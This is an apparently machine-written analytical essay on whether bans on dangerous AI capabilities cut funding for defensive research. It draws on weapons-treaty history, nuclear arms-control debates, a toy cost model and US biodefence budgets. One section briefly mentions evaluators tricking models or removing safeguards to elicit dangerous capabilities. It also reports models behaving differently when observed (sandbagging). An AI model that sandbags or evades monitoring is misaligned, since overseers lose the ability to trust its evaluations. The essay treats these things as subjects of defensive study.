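# Whether Bans on Dangerous AI Capabilities Reduce Funding for Defensive Research

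## What is banned, what counts as defence, and what the claim says

A capability ban is a rule that forbids making, having or using a class of capabilities. Treaties, statutes, grant conditions and company policies can all impose one. In artificial intelligence (AI), researchers and campaigners have discussed bans on systems that help people build weapons of mass destruction, that break into computers without permission or that copy themselves beyond human control. Defensive research is work on detecting, evaluating, protecting against or recovering from such capabilities.

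One objection to capability bans is that they may reduce funding for defensive research. Once a government has outlawed a danger, its officials may consider the problem solved and stop funding research on it. Stigma, the bad reputation of a capability and sometimes of anyone who works on it, could have the same effect with or without a law, since a funder may not want to be associated with a project that involves nerve gas or child abuse imagery.

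As of December 2026, no general ban on dangerous AI capabilities is in force, so nobody can yet test the objection against one. There is a longer record for chemical and biological weapons, which governments restricted in stages between 1925 and 1997. Some governments kept funding defence against weapons they had given up.

### Three questions inside one claim

The objection runs together a claim about budgets, a claim about causes and a claim about safety. Each needs its own evidence.

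Budget records can show whether defensive funding fell, though they may be less clear than they look. The American biological weapons programme had offensive and defensive parts from the start, according to *United States Biological Overview*, a history by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative. A laboratory that grows anthrax for a bomb can also use it to test a vaccine. Anyone who later divides such a budget into offence and defence has to decide how to count the shared laboratory, and that decision can affect how large any fall in defensive funding appears.

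It is harder to show that the ban caused the fall. President Richard Nixon ended the offensive programme in 1969 partly because, according to NTI, he was convinced that biological weapons had little tactical use and were a poor deterrent compared with nuclear weapons. That belief would have given him reason both to support a treaty and to spend less on defence, so the treaty and the cut could have happened together without either causing the other.

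A funding cut does not necessarily weaken defence, because money is only an input. If a ban makes attacks less likely, a smaller budget may protect people just as well. A larger budget may also add little protection. After the attacks of 2001, the United States set up BioWatch, a programme that put air samplers in more than 30 cities to detect an airborne biological attack early. NTI counts 56 false alarms between 2003 and 2011 and reports that public faith in the programme fell. The amount of research can also fall while spending stays the same. If a new rule slows every experiment, the same grant pays for fewer of them.

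A drop in funding after a treaty therefore proves very little by itself. A ban could also damage defence without reducing funding, for instance by making it illegal for a well-funded laboratory to obtain what it needs to study.

### The kinds of ban on AI

Article 5 of the AI Act, the European Union's general statute on AI, prohibits a list of practices, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two more. The additions cover AI systems that generate or alter realistic intimate imagery of an identifiable person without that person's consent, and systems that generate or alter child sexual abuse material. Both prohibitions took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce them, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover (The Brussels Times,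 *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026).

Even these prohibitions do not ban the capability itself. The operative wording, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it. A company that supplies a system breaks the rule if it intends the system to make such material, or if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the company lacks adequate safeguards. A user breaks it only by using a system for the purpose of making the material. In the regulation's preamble, EU legislators add that the prohibition should not prevent companies from developing the technical ability to generate images and video. A laboratory may therefore still build an image generator that could be misused. The AI Act also exempts systems made solely for scientific research,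 as the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms.

Red lines are proposed limits that AI systems or their developers must never cross. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, written by members of one of its councils, divides them into limits on unacceptable uses, which constrain people, and limits on unacceptable behaviours, which constrain the system whatever its user asks for. One of its examples is a rule that AI systems must not help malicious actors develop biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The paper stresses that listing a red line does not mean advocating that it become law, and it concedes that the weapons rule is hard to define, because what counts as effective advice depends on the recipient's intent and background knowledge.

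Campaigners took the idea to the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025 as the Global Call for AI Red Lines. That December, 76 experts from 16 countries met in London to discuss possible red lines, and The Future Society, one of the campaign's founding organisations, published the results as *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*. The ideas gathered "notable support" without full consensus, and they vary considerably in what they would restrict. Participants proposed keeping systems with superhuman powers of persuasion from public release, which would still allow laboratories to study them. They also discussed an outright ban on systems that update their own weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned) in real time. Unless the drafters wrote an exemption, that ban would apply to laboratory research too, and a researcher could not lawfully build such a system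 to learn how it might escape monitoring.

Lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a further human decision, are also on the London group's list of red-line domains. The proposed scope of a ban is unsettled. The World Economic Forum's contributors suggest a rule against AI systems physically attacking humans, but allow for a possible exception where a military has authorised the system and it complies with the laws of war. With that exception, the rule would regulate these weapons rather than abolish them. No treaty banning the whole class is in force.

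AI developers have also set limits for themselves. The Future Society cites Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as examples. Under these policies, the company tests its models for dangerous abilities and commits to stronger precautions when a model reaches a stated threshold. Participants in London wanted regulators to measure whether companies keep these commitments. A threshold binds only the company that adopts it, and that company can rewrite it. Unlike a flat prohibition, it also depends on measurement, since a developer that stops testing cannot know when it has reached its own limit.

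### What defensive research on AI involves

Much of the defensive work on AI starts with dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a system can do a specified harmful thing and how well. One method is the uplift study, in which researchers give the same task to people working alone, to people working with an AI system and sometimes to the system by itself. The uplift is how much better people do with the system than without it. The London participants recommended such studies for deciding whether a system had crossed a red line on manipulation, and the same design suits questions about pathogens or computer intrusion.

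Detection means noticing harm when it happens. It includes software that recognises generated abuse imagery, systems that spot users trying to misuse a model, and tools that check a model's written reasoning for signs of hidden aims. Countermeasures make the harm less likely or less severe. EU legislators list several for image generators in the preamble to the 2026 regulation, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output. They consider safeguards adequate if these match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the harmful output or make it sufficiently less likely. A company can hardly meet that standard unless someone has done the research that establishes the state of the art.

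Some of this work has to bring out the dangerous capability to study it. If an evaluator asks a model for help with a nerve agent and the model refuses, the evaluator still doesn't know whether the model has the knowledge or whether a more persistent user could extract it. To find out, the evaluator has to rephrase the request, trick the model, or work with a version from which the developer has removed the safeguards. The Future Society also reports that some advanced models have behaved differently when they detected that they were being observed, which researchers call sandbagging. Mild testing could make such a model seem safer than it is.

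Detectors and filters raise the same problem. A classifier generally needs examples of dangerous output to learn to recognise it, and nobody knows whether a filter works until someone has tried hard to get past it. Defensive researchers therefore make, briefly and on a small scale, what the ban is meant to prevent. How a ban treats them depends on its wording, and the two weapons treaties differ on this.

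### How the weapons treaties protect defence

The story of these treaties runs through six dates.

- 1925: In the Geneva Protocol, governments prohibit the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. They leave states free to make and keep them.
- 1969: On 25 November President Nixon renounces offensive biological weapons for the United States and keeps a defensive programme.
- 1972: The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opens for signature on 10 April.
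- 1975: The BWC enters into force on 26 March.
- 1993: The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) opens for signature.
- 1997: The CWC enters into force.

The BWC closed the gap that the Protocol had left. UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page by the United Nations disarmament office, lists developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring and retaining among the acts that states give up under Article I. The article also contains a protective exemption, which permits research for defence. States may keep biological agents and toxins if the type and quantity are justified for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" (prophylactic means preventing disease, as a vaccine does). Anthrax, for example, can be lawful to keep for vaccine research but not for making weapons. The ICRC's *The Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the International Committee of the Red Cross, therefore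 describes the ban on agents as "not absolute".

That wording covers germs and toxins. Article I separately bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use them for hostile purposes, with no exemption for protective purposes. This omission has mattered for projects that American officials regarded as defensive. NTI recounts that the US Central Intelligence Agency built and tested a biological cluster bomb based on a Soviet model, and that a Pentagon agency built a facility to produce and dry harmless bacterial spores, to see whether a non-state group could make a weapon. Mark Wheelis and Malcolm Dando argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2003 that these projects might violate the convention and could indicate secret offensive work under the name of defence.

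The ban's scope depends largely on what "designed" means. The United States once argued, in objecting to another state's reservation, that the ban covers only items whose design shows they could have no other use, or items that somebody intended for the forbidden use. The ICRC remarks that few weapons would meet such criteria. The BWC also has no inspectors who could look at a disputed project and rule on it. Diplomats negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and site visits, but the United States rejected it in July 2001 and the talks collapsed. The exemption therefore gives defenders wide latitude but leaves them open to suspicion. According to NTI, other governments have used the secrecy around American projects as an excuse for keeping their own programmes closed.

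Article II, paragraph 9, of the CWC lists the purposes that the treaty does not prohibit, including industry, agriculture, medicine, research, law enforcement, certain military uses that do not rely on poisoning people, and "protective purposes", meaning those directly related to protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the treaty, explains in *Ensuring Preparedness* that states will still want to protect their populations in case somebody uses the weapons anyway.

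A separate article, the OPCW's *Article X*, covers defence. It preserves every party's right to research, develop, produce, acquire, transfer and use means of protection. The article's list of assistance suggests that these include detectors and alarms, protective equipment, decontaminants, antidotes and treatments, and advice on all of these. In return, each party must send the OPCW information on its national protective programme every year.

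The treaty is much stricter about Schedule 1, its list of the most dangerous chemicals. These include nerve and blister agents with little or no legitimate use outside research, medicine and protection, according to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance*. Part VI of the treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, published on the US government's Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets the limits. For all permitted purposes together, a state may hold no more than 1 tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals at any time and acquire no more than 1 tonne in a year. It may make them at a single small-scale facility, where no reaction vessel exceeds 100 litres. For protective purposes, it may use one more site to produce up to 10 kilograms a year. Inspectors visit both sites, and the state must file declarations before and after each year's work.

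The annex lets laboratories synthesise less than 100 grams a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes without declaring it or admitting inspectors, but this exemption does not cover protective work. A chemist can therefore make a few grams of nerve agent at the bench to develop a drug, but to test a gas mask must get the same amount from one of the two approved sites or from another state. The rule makes it harder to disguise a small weapons laboratory as a defensive one, and it creates more paperwork for defensive researchers than for pharmacologists.

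Neither exemption requires a government to pay for anything in particular. Article X gives a state the right to conduct protective research and requires it to report on its programme, but sets no minimum size for that programme. The closest thing to a spending duty is a commitment to help other parties under attack or threat. A state can meet it by contributing to a voluntary fund, agreeing to supply equipment on demand, or merely declaring what help it might give.

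## Theory: how a ban could lower or raise spending on defence

The weapons treaties allow defensive research and let governments decide how much to fund. Since at least the 1960s, people have argued about how arms agreements affect such decisions, mostly in connection with American nuclear forces. Critics of the agreements predicted a lulling effect, in which defensive effort falls because an agreement makes the threat seem smaller than it is. In some cases agreements had a stimulating effect, in which effort rose because the agreement created a duty to verify, or because sceptics obtained money for defence in exchange for their support.

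### The argument over nuclear treaties

In 1963 the US Senate held hearings on the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which ended American and Soviet nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center research institute, collected the critics' warnings in *Lulling and Stifling* (Arms Control Wonk, 2014). Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators that the Chiefs' most serious reservations came from fear of "a euphoria in the West", which he thought would make the United States and its allies less willing to keep up their military effort.

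The Chiefs asked for "safeguards" in return for accepting the treaty, and the Senate insisted on them. Krepon credits these safeguards with more than 700 underground tests. Some of those tests would probably have happened anyway, but Scoville (1977) reports that both superpowers tested at a higher rate after the treaty than before, and that President Kennedy had to permit extensive underground testing to win wide support. The warning that the treaty would have a lulling effect had helped to increase testing. Such warnings are hard to judge afterwards, because they may be the reason a budget did not fall.

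By 1983 Richard Perle, a Pentagon official, had extended the worry to democracies in general, saying that they would not make sacrifices for their security "in the absence of a sense of danger" and that each impression of Soviet-American cooperation weakened that sense. Lewis (2009), in *The Lulling Effect of Arms Control*, reprints the remark and adds that Bob Joseph, another American official, later used the argument against the inspection protocol for the BWC. Caspar Weinberger, Perle's former superior at the Pentagon, warned of complacency over the CWC in 1997.

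Henry Kissinger had already replied to this kind of criticism when he sought support for SALT I, the 1972 Soviet-American agreement on long-range nuclear missiles. He argued that a country should not have to keep up international tension to fund programmes it needs for its survival anyway, though he did not deny that euphoria might follow. That may be right, but it does not answer Perle's claim, which was about what voters and legislators actually do.

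Carnesale and Haass (1987), in *Superpower Arms Control*, brought together case studies of past agreements to test such claims, including a chapter by Sean Lynn-Jones on lulling and stimulating effects. *Foreign Affairs* summarised the book's finding on whether agreements lull the United States into spending less on defence as "quite the contrary". The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which commissioned the study, had an obvious interest in that finding. However, Trachtenberg (2021), a firm critic of arms control, agrees in *Overselling and Underperforming* that the treaties did not reduce American military expenditure. He writes that successive administrations sought Senate approval for them by promising to modernise nuclear forces, and complains that the modernisation often failed to follow.

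Both of his observations can be true, since a military budget can hold steady while particular programmes shrink. Defensive research is a small part of that budget and could disappear without visibly changing the total, so the 1987 finding doesn't show whether treaties harm that research.

Trachtenberg's colleagues also point to a tension in what treaty supporters promise. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Proceedings* (2025) lists both lower defence costs and sustained support for modernisation among the claimed benefits. William Van Cleave, who had served on the American SALT delegation, made a similar complaint in 1972. He objected that officials said the agreement would achieve its main goals only if the country went ahead with arms programmes that the agreement did not restrict.

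In the newest restatement, *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (2026), Michaela Dodge argues that the United States holds back programmes that would violate only the "spirit" of an agreement, while its rivals ignore terms they find inconvenient. One of her examples is the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, whose terms the United States has followed even though the Senate rejected it. She adds that the United States delayed, scaled down or stopped its nuclear modernisation as soon as the Cold War ended. But the collapse of the Soviet Union could explain much of that even without treaties.

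Earlier cuts also have other possible explanations. Albert Wohlstetter (1974) found that American spending on strategic nuclear forces had been declining from a plateau reached in 1956–1961, so the decline began before the test ban and well before SALT. He used the figures to argue that Washington was neglecting to match a Soviet build-up, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy*. The whole defence budget fell by 35 per cent between 1968 and 1976, according to a Hoover Institution account that links the fall to defeat in Vietnam. During those years, President Nixon renounced biological weapons and the BWC opened for signature. A cut in American biological defence could reasonably be blamed on the treaty only if it was steeper than the general cut.

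Increases in spending are no easier to interpret. American defence spending rose from $317 billion to $426 billion between 1981 and 1986, and major nuclear treaties followed in 1987 and 1991. In *Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization*, Woolf (2020) doubts the popular view that this spending won the treaties, partly because the talks behind the 1991 treaty made no progress while the budget was growing. The increase also came before both treaties, which is evidence against it being a response to either. Woolf notes of an earlier case that events cannot be rerun without the spending.

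Woolf's earlier case shows that dates alone can mislead about why a government gives up a defence. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 banned nationwide defences against long-range missiles but let each side protect limited areas. The United States did so at one site in North Dakota, which it closed after a brief period of operation in the mid-1970s. She gives cost-effectiveness as the reason, though the dates might suggest that the treaty lulled Washington into giving up even the defence it could lawfully keep.

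All of this evidence concerns missiles, warheads and general military budgets. Military services and contractors argue for nuclear forces, but a vaccine or detector programme may have fewer advocates when a treaty comes up for a vote. The nuclear debate is therefore more useful for identifying how a ban might affect defensive research than for estimating the size of the effect.

### How a ban could reduce defensive research

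The lulling effect occurs when officials see that rivals have signed a ban, lower their estimate of the chance of attack, and move money to dangers that look undiminished. British ministers, for instance, linked a cut in biological defence to the BWC. This reasoning is sometimes sound. Bunn (1990) argued in *Arms Control's Enduring Worth* that detailed verification helps governments detect a rival's change of course in time to respond, and that NATO could rely more on reserves if it had months of warning. A government with enough warning can safely keep less defence ready. The BWC has no inspectors, so its members have much weaker grounds for doing so.

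Defence can also lose money and staff even if nobody's view of the threat changes. An offensive weapons programme may pay for the containment laboratory, the animal house and most of the specialists, while defensive researchers pay only for their own experiments. Suppose the laboratory costs $40 million a year to run and the defensive programme contributes $10 million. If a ban closes the offensive programme, the defensive researchers must either find the other $30 million or move out. If they find the money, the defensive budget quadruples but funds no additional research.

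Knowledge of offence may decay more slowly. Someone designing an air sampler needs to know realistically how an attacker would release an agent, and some of that knowledge is held by people who once worked on weapons. After a ban, they retire and nobody trains successors. The defensive programme can keep its budget for years while its staff become worse at judging which attacks are plausible. Staff can recover some of the knowledge through experiments under a protective exemption, but those experiments cost money.

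Stigma affects people who have a choice about the work. A charity may turn down a project that the law clearly allows, and a young chemist may decide that such a job would look bad later. A defence ministry is probably less sensitive to stigma than a university.

Legal risk raises the cost of each experiment, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for a chemist who needs nerve agent to test a gas mask. Licences, declarations and legal advice take money and staff time. A funder might respond by buying less research, paying more for it, or both.

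Finally, a defensive project may look like cheating, as the CIA's biological cluster bomb did to its critics. A government that expects accusations can cancel such work or make it secret. Historians using public records can't tell money that was moved into a classified budget from money that was cut. If Dodge is right about American deference to the "spirit" of agreements, cancellation may be common, though her examples come from nuclear weapons and missile defence.

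### How a ban could increase it

Money that a government no longer spends on offence could pay for defence. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, a review of the scholarly debate, lists freeing resources from military competition as an aim of disarmament. But the advocates it describes want the money for peaceful causes such as social justice. Bunn quoted an estimate that further agreements could nearly halve the American defence budget by 2000, and he expected the public to demand a "peace dividend". Defensive research would have to compete for these savings with every other use of public money. It is more likely to receive them if one agency runs both the offensive and defensive programmes and may keep what it saves.

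Verifying a ban can raise spending on defence, because inspectors need instruments that identify a forbidden substance and laboratories that can confirm the result, and both are also useful against an attacker. How much governments buy depends on how much inspection they will accept. Jane Vaynman, a political scientist, helped develop a theory that the main obstacle to arms control is the need for monitoring to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the inspected state. Governments that cannot strike that balance may agree on a treaty with little verification, which would require little spending. Even when a treaty requires more, governments still have to fund it. In a post for Arms Control Wonk, Krepon accused opponents of arms control of resisting full funding for treaty implementation and blocking the modernisation of monitoring systems.

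Bargains with sceptics have the clearest precedent, in the safeguards of 1963. Trachtenberg reports that the Senate approved New START, the 2010 nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, on assurances that the Obama administration would rebuild American nuclear forces. Allies, like senators, may need reassurance. Cameron argues that American policymakers weighed the interest in arms control that they shared with Moscow against their commitment to protect allies. A bargain with sceptics funds whatever they want. In 1963 they wanted nuclear tests, and the next group may not ask for detectors or vaccines. The government may also break its promise once it has the votes.

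### What each channel would look like in the records

Several of these channels could lead to the same total spending on defence. The table lists the other effects each channel should have.

| Channel | Defensive spending | Research volume | Further signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat seems smaller | Falls | Falls | Officials cite the ban when they cut; masks and vaccines lose money too |
| Loss of shared laboratories and staff | Falls, or rises if defence takes over the bills | Falls | The change follows the closure of offensive sites and is absent in countries that had none |
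| Decay of knowledge | Changes little at first | Holds up while quality falls | Problems appear years later, as veterans retire |
| Stigma | Falls, mainly among civilian funders | Falls | Funders and recruits refuse lawful work, sometimes before any ban exists |
| Legal risk | Falls or rises | Falls | Regulated work slows when the rule takes effect; similar unregulated work does not |
| Resemblance to cheating | Falls, or moves into secret budgets | Falls for weapon-like projects | Vaccine research continues while realistic weapon tests stop |
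| Money freed from offence | Rises | Rises | Offensive cuts and defensive increases appear together, often in one agency |
| Verification duties | Rises | Rises for detection | The increase is larger under treaties with inspectors |
| Bargains with sceptics | Rises | Rises if the government keeps its word | Pledges cluster around the ratification vote |

Comparing countries can help show why defensive budgets fall after a ban. A state that never had an offensive programme may still come to see the threat as smaller, but it has no laboratories shared between offensive and defensive work to lose. If its defensive budget falls as steeply as a former weapons state's, the loss of shared laboratories is unlikely to be the main cause.

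### A worked example

A small model with invented numbers illustrates why it can be correct to spend less on defence after a ban, and why spending can rise while protection weakens. It does not describe how legislatures set budgets.

A funder chooses D, the number of units of defensive research to buy in a year. The annual chance of an attack is p, and an attack would cause a loss of L if there were no research. Each unit costs c, and k measures how effective a unit is. The funder wants to minimise

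pL·exp(−kD) + cD.

The first term is the expected loss that remains after the research has done its work, and the second is the research bill. Another unit is worth buying as long as it prevents more expected loss than it costs. The funder stops where kpL·exp(−kD) = c, which gives the best volume:

D* = (1/k)·ln(kpL/c).

Let p be 0.02 and L be $10 billion, so the expected loss without research is $200 million a year. Let k be 0.1, meaning that each unit of research removes roughly a tenth of the remaining loss, and let c be $1 million.

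| Situation | Units of research | Spending | Expected loss remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 30 | $30m | $10m |
| Ban halves the risk, and the funder knows it | 23 | $23m | $10m |
| Ban halves the risk, but the funder believes it fell to a quarter | 16 | $16m | $20m |
| Ban leaves the risk unchanged and doubles the unit cost | 23 | $46m | $20m |

If the ban really halves the risk, the funder can cut research by nearly a quarter and leave people as well protected as before. Only the further cut, from 23 units to 16, is a lulling effect. It saves $7 million but adds $10 million to the expected loss. An observer who knew the budget but not the true risk could not tell how much of the cut was justified.

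Doubling the unit cost raises spending by about half, because the funder still finds most of the research worth buying, but research volume falls and the expected loss doubles. From budget records alone, the ban would appear to have stimulated defence. Spending rises with unit cost only while the funder wants more than 1/k units, which is 10 here. Once a unit costs more than about $7.4 million, further price rises reduce spending as well. A funder with a fixed budget does worse, because $30 million buys only 15 units at the doubled price and leaves an expected loss of about $45 million.

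In this model, money freed from offence increases spending on defence only if the funder could not already afford all the defensive research worth buying. For example, it would help a funder whose $20 million could not cover the 30 units worth buying.

The model represents decay of knowledge as a fall in k, the effectiveness of each unit of research. If the ban halves k but leaves the risk and the unit cost unchanged, the best response is to buy 46 units for $46 million, and the expected loss still doubles to $20 million. Doubling the unit cost instead leads to the same spending and expected loss, but with half as much research.

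## Budget records: American biological defence after 1969

American budget papers track spending on biological defence through President Nixon's renunciation of offensive biological weapons in 1969 and the opening of the BWC for signature in 1972. Spending on research that officials labelled defensive rose in the first full budget year after the renunciation, but the defensive programme as a whole shrank by a third or more over the next two years. It is less clear whether the programme ended up smaller than the defensive part of the old one, because offence and defence had shared many costs, and even less clear how much of the decline the ban caused.

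### The Army's figures

The longest series comes from *US Army Activity in the U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*, a classified history that the Army completed in February 1977. The US Army (2009) released a redacted copy after a freedom-of-information request. The history puts funding for the Army's biological programmes at $38 million in fiscal year 1966 and $31 million in 1969. It describes the defensive programme as having stabilised by 1973, with funding of $11.8 million, but a later chapter gives $10.2 million for that year, rising to $14.4 million in 1976.

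The records give two figures for 1973, with no explanation of the difference. The lower one is for the "total RDTE effort" (research, development, test and evaluation). The higher one may also include some equipment or running costs, or one figure may be planned spending and the other actual spending. The gap of $1.6 million is small beside the fall from $31 million, so it seems safest to treat the two figures as a range.

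Inflation matters more, so the table converts each amount to 1969 dollars using the US consumer price index, which rose 21 per cent between 1969 and 1973 and 55 per cent between 1969 and 1976. The conversion is approximate because fiscal years then ran from July to June and laboratory costs may not have followed consumer prices. The figures for 1970 to 1972 come from a government review of November 1970. The figures for 1981 and 1987 are commonly quoted, but their scope may differ from that of the Army's figures.

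| Fiscal year | What the figure covers | Current dollars | 1969 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Offence and defence | $38m | $43m |
| 1969 | Offence and defence | $31m | $31m |
| 1970 | Offence and defence; the ban came mid-year | $24.9m | $23.6m |
| 1971 | Defence | $17.5m | $15.9m |
| 1972 | Defence, as proposed | $16.5m | $14.5m |
| 1973 | Defence | $10.2m–11.8m | $8.4m–9.8m |
| 1976 | Defence | $14.4m | $9.3m |
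| 1981 | Defence | $14.9m | $6.0m |
| 1987 | Defence, as expected | $73.2m | $23.6m |

Much of the apparent recovery in spending in the mid-1970s was inflation. Between 1973 and 1976, spending rose by 22 or 41 per cent in current dollars, depending on the 1973 figure used, but after inflation the change was between a 5 per cent fall and a 10 per cent rise. By 1981 the budget had grown by another half a million dollars, but its purchasing power was about a third lower than in 1976.

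A much larger total from 1969 is a poor starting point because most of it went to non-biological weapons. Pentagon officials told Congress that chemical and biological work would cost $350 million that year, according to a statement in the House Committee on Appropriations' *Department of Defense Appropriations for 1970* (1969). Of that, $139 million was for smoke, flame and incendiary weapons, and $81 million was for riot-control munitions, which were in heavy demand in Vietnam. Research and development on chemical and biological weapons took $90 million, about a third of it for biological work.

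### How much of the 1969 budget was for defence

The 1969 budget of $31 million included weapons research, but the later figure of about $11 million did not. If defence had received only a small part of the 1969 budget, its funding could have risen even as the total fell. In current dollars, defence lost money only if it had received more than about 33 to 38 per cent of the 1969 budget ($10.2 million to $11.8 million of the $31 million). Adjusted for inflation, the threshold is between 27 and 31 per cent.

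The policy review that led to Nixon's decision, National Security Study Memorandum 59 (NSSM 59), does not show the actual share, because neither of its two versions divides biological research into offence and defence. The October version, the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), lists $34.9 million a year for the biological programme. The November version, which has the same title, lists $36.4 million because the group added $1.5 million for replenishing stockpiles. Both include $29.4 million for research and $5.5 million for keeping the production plant ready, or the plant and stockpile together.

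The group did divide its figure for chemical research into categories, so the biological figures can be estimated by subtraction. For fiscal 1970 it listed $8 million for general chemical research, $20 million for offence, $19 million for defence and $11 million for testing. The Pentagon's combined figures for chemical and biological research in fiscal 1969 were $9 million, $31 million, $30 million and $20 million, respectively. Subtracting gives estimates of $1 million for general biological research, $11 million each for offence and defence, and $9 million for testing.

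This estimate is rough because the two sets of figures come from different years and the 1970 set was a proposal, although the proposed total of $32 million is close to the Army's $31 million for 1969. By this estimate, research labelled defensive made up about 35 per cent of the budget, which is within the break-even range.

That still leaves $10 million in general research and testing that served both offensive and defensive work. The next table shows three ways of treating this money and compares each result with the Army's range for 1973.

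| What counts as defence in 1969 | Defence in 1969 | Change by 1973, current dollars | Change by 1973, after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only research labelled defensive | $11m | −7% to +7% | −23% to −11% |
| That, plus half of general research and testing | $16m | −36% to −26% | −47% to −39% |
| Everything not labelled offensive | $21m | −51% to −44% | −60% to −54% |

The first row probably makes the 1973 defence budget look too large relative to 1969. That budget had to cover defence's own testing and general research, so a fair comparison should include some of those costs in 1969 too. The last row makes the 1973 budget look too small, since weapons developers certainly used the test ranges. A fall of roughly 40 per cent after inflation is a reasonable central guess, but it assumes an even split of the shared costs, for which there is no direct evidence.

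### The first years after the ban

A year after Nixon's announcement, the same group of officials, the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group, broke down the biological programme's budget by purpose in its *Annual Review of United States Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* (1970). The testing figure in the table below is the research subtotal minus the other research lines.

| $ millions | 1970 | 1971 | 1972 (proposed) |
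|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive research | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| General investigations | 6.1 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Defence against biological agents | 4.2 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Defensive equipment | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| Testing | 4.1 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Stockpile and production plant | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 24.9 | 17.5 | 16.5 |

The two lines labelled as defence rose 42 per cent in a year, from $6.7 million to $9.5 million, while the total fell 30 per cent. This looks like money moving from offence to defence within one agency. The agencies behind NSSM 59 had agreed that defence deserved more emphasis whatever the president decided about weapons, and for a year the budget matched that advice.

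Some of the increase may have been offensive research relabelled as defensive. Offensive research lost $3.5 million and defence gained $2.8 million, and the new policy allowed research into offensive aspects of biological agents where defenders needed it. A scientist who had studied how an agent survives in the air could have continued the same experiments under a defensive heading. Fiscal year 1970 is also a poor baseline, because the ban came almost five months into it. Offensive spending may have stopped before the year ended, and managers may already have begun to move money.

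Testing fell by half. Congress had restricted the transport and open-air testing of biological agents in November 1969, a few days before Nixon's announcement, and the group reported no open-air biological tests during the year and none planned. The cut also affected defensive work, because detectors and protective equipment need trials too.

From 1971 onwards the budget contained no offensive research, so comparing those years does not require an estimate of how earlier spending was split between offence and defence. Funding fell from $17.5 million in 1971 to between $10.2 million and $11.8 million in 1973, a drop of 33 to 42 per cent in current dollars and 38 to 47 per cent after inflation. This is the best evidence in the American records that defence lost money after the ban.

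Accounting may exaggerate even this loss. The Army was breaking up the weapons establishment at Fort Detrick in Maryland, where offensive and defensive researchers had worked together. In April 1972 it moved the fort from the command that ran weapons development to the Army's Surgeon General. Engineers working on detectors went to Edgewood Arsenal, also in Maryland. The crop-disease scientists went to the Department of Agriculture with their equipment and laboratories to continue defensive work. Their costs would have left the Army's budget but remained in the government's. The early budgets may also have included the cost of keeping half-empty laboratories open, though not the $11.5 million for destroying the weapons, which officials held in a separate account.

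The reorganisation disrupted research as well as the accounts. In November 1970 the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group reported that medical research would stay at Fort Detrick and detection work might go to Edgewood, but that officials had not yet chosen sites for the rest.

### What else was reducing the budget

Funding began to fall well before the ban. According to the November version of NSSM 59 by the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group, spending on biological research peaked at $39 million in fiscal 1964, and the Pentagon then reduced it to $30 million. The Army's historians blamed the cost of the Vietnam War and the growing effort at the United Nations to reach a disarmament agreement. The second reason complicates comparing budgets before and after the ban, because the prospect of a ban may already have been lowering the earlier ones.

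Between 1966 and 1969 the Army's biological programmes lost 28 per cent of their purchasing power, or about 10 per cent a year. If the defensive budget was $16 million in 1969 and kept shrinking at that rate, it would have been about $10 million in 1973, in 1969 dollars. The actual figure was slightly lower, at $8.4 million to $9.8 million, which suggests that the ban made little difference. But defence may have been cut less than weapons before 1969. Cyrus Vance, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, told senators in 1967 that the Pentagon had been giving defence more emphasis in the previous few years. If the defensive budget had been holding steady before 1969, its later fall needs another explanation.

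For comparison, the whole defence budget fell by 35 per cent between 1968 and 1976. Biological defence received $9.3 million in 1976, measured in 1969 dollars, so its funding fell more steeply only if it had started with more than about $14 million, or 46 per cent of the 1969 biological budget. Splitting shared costs evenly gives a starting figure just above that amount, while the narrower definition gives one well below it. Biological defence may therefore have done somewhat worse than the military as a whole, but the evidence is weak.

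The steepest drop in the series comes in fiscal 1973, which began less than three months after the BWC opened for signature. The timing alone does not establish a lulling effect. The 1972 figure is a proposal from late 1970, so some of the fall may have happened earlier than the table suggests, and the reorganisation of Fort Detrick took place in the same period. The Army's historians cited the disarmament talks when they explained the decline before 1969, but did not single out the treaty as a reason for the later one.

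In July 1969 the Senate Armed Services Committee voted to remove all $16 million that the military had requested for research on offensive chemical and biological agents. It left the defensive programmes intact, according to *Chemical Warfare U.S. Bid To Cut Programme* (1969), a version of a New York Times report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press. (The newspaper printed "defensive uses" where it evidently meant offensive ones.) In November, negotiators from the two chambers settled on a smaller cut of $10.5 million to research on agents and delivery systems. These votes suggest that public anger about the weapons did not automatically turn legislators against defence.

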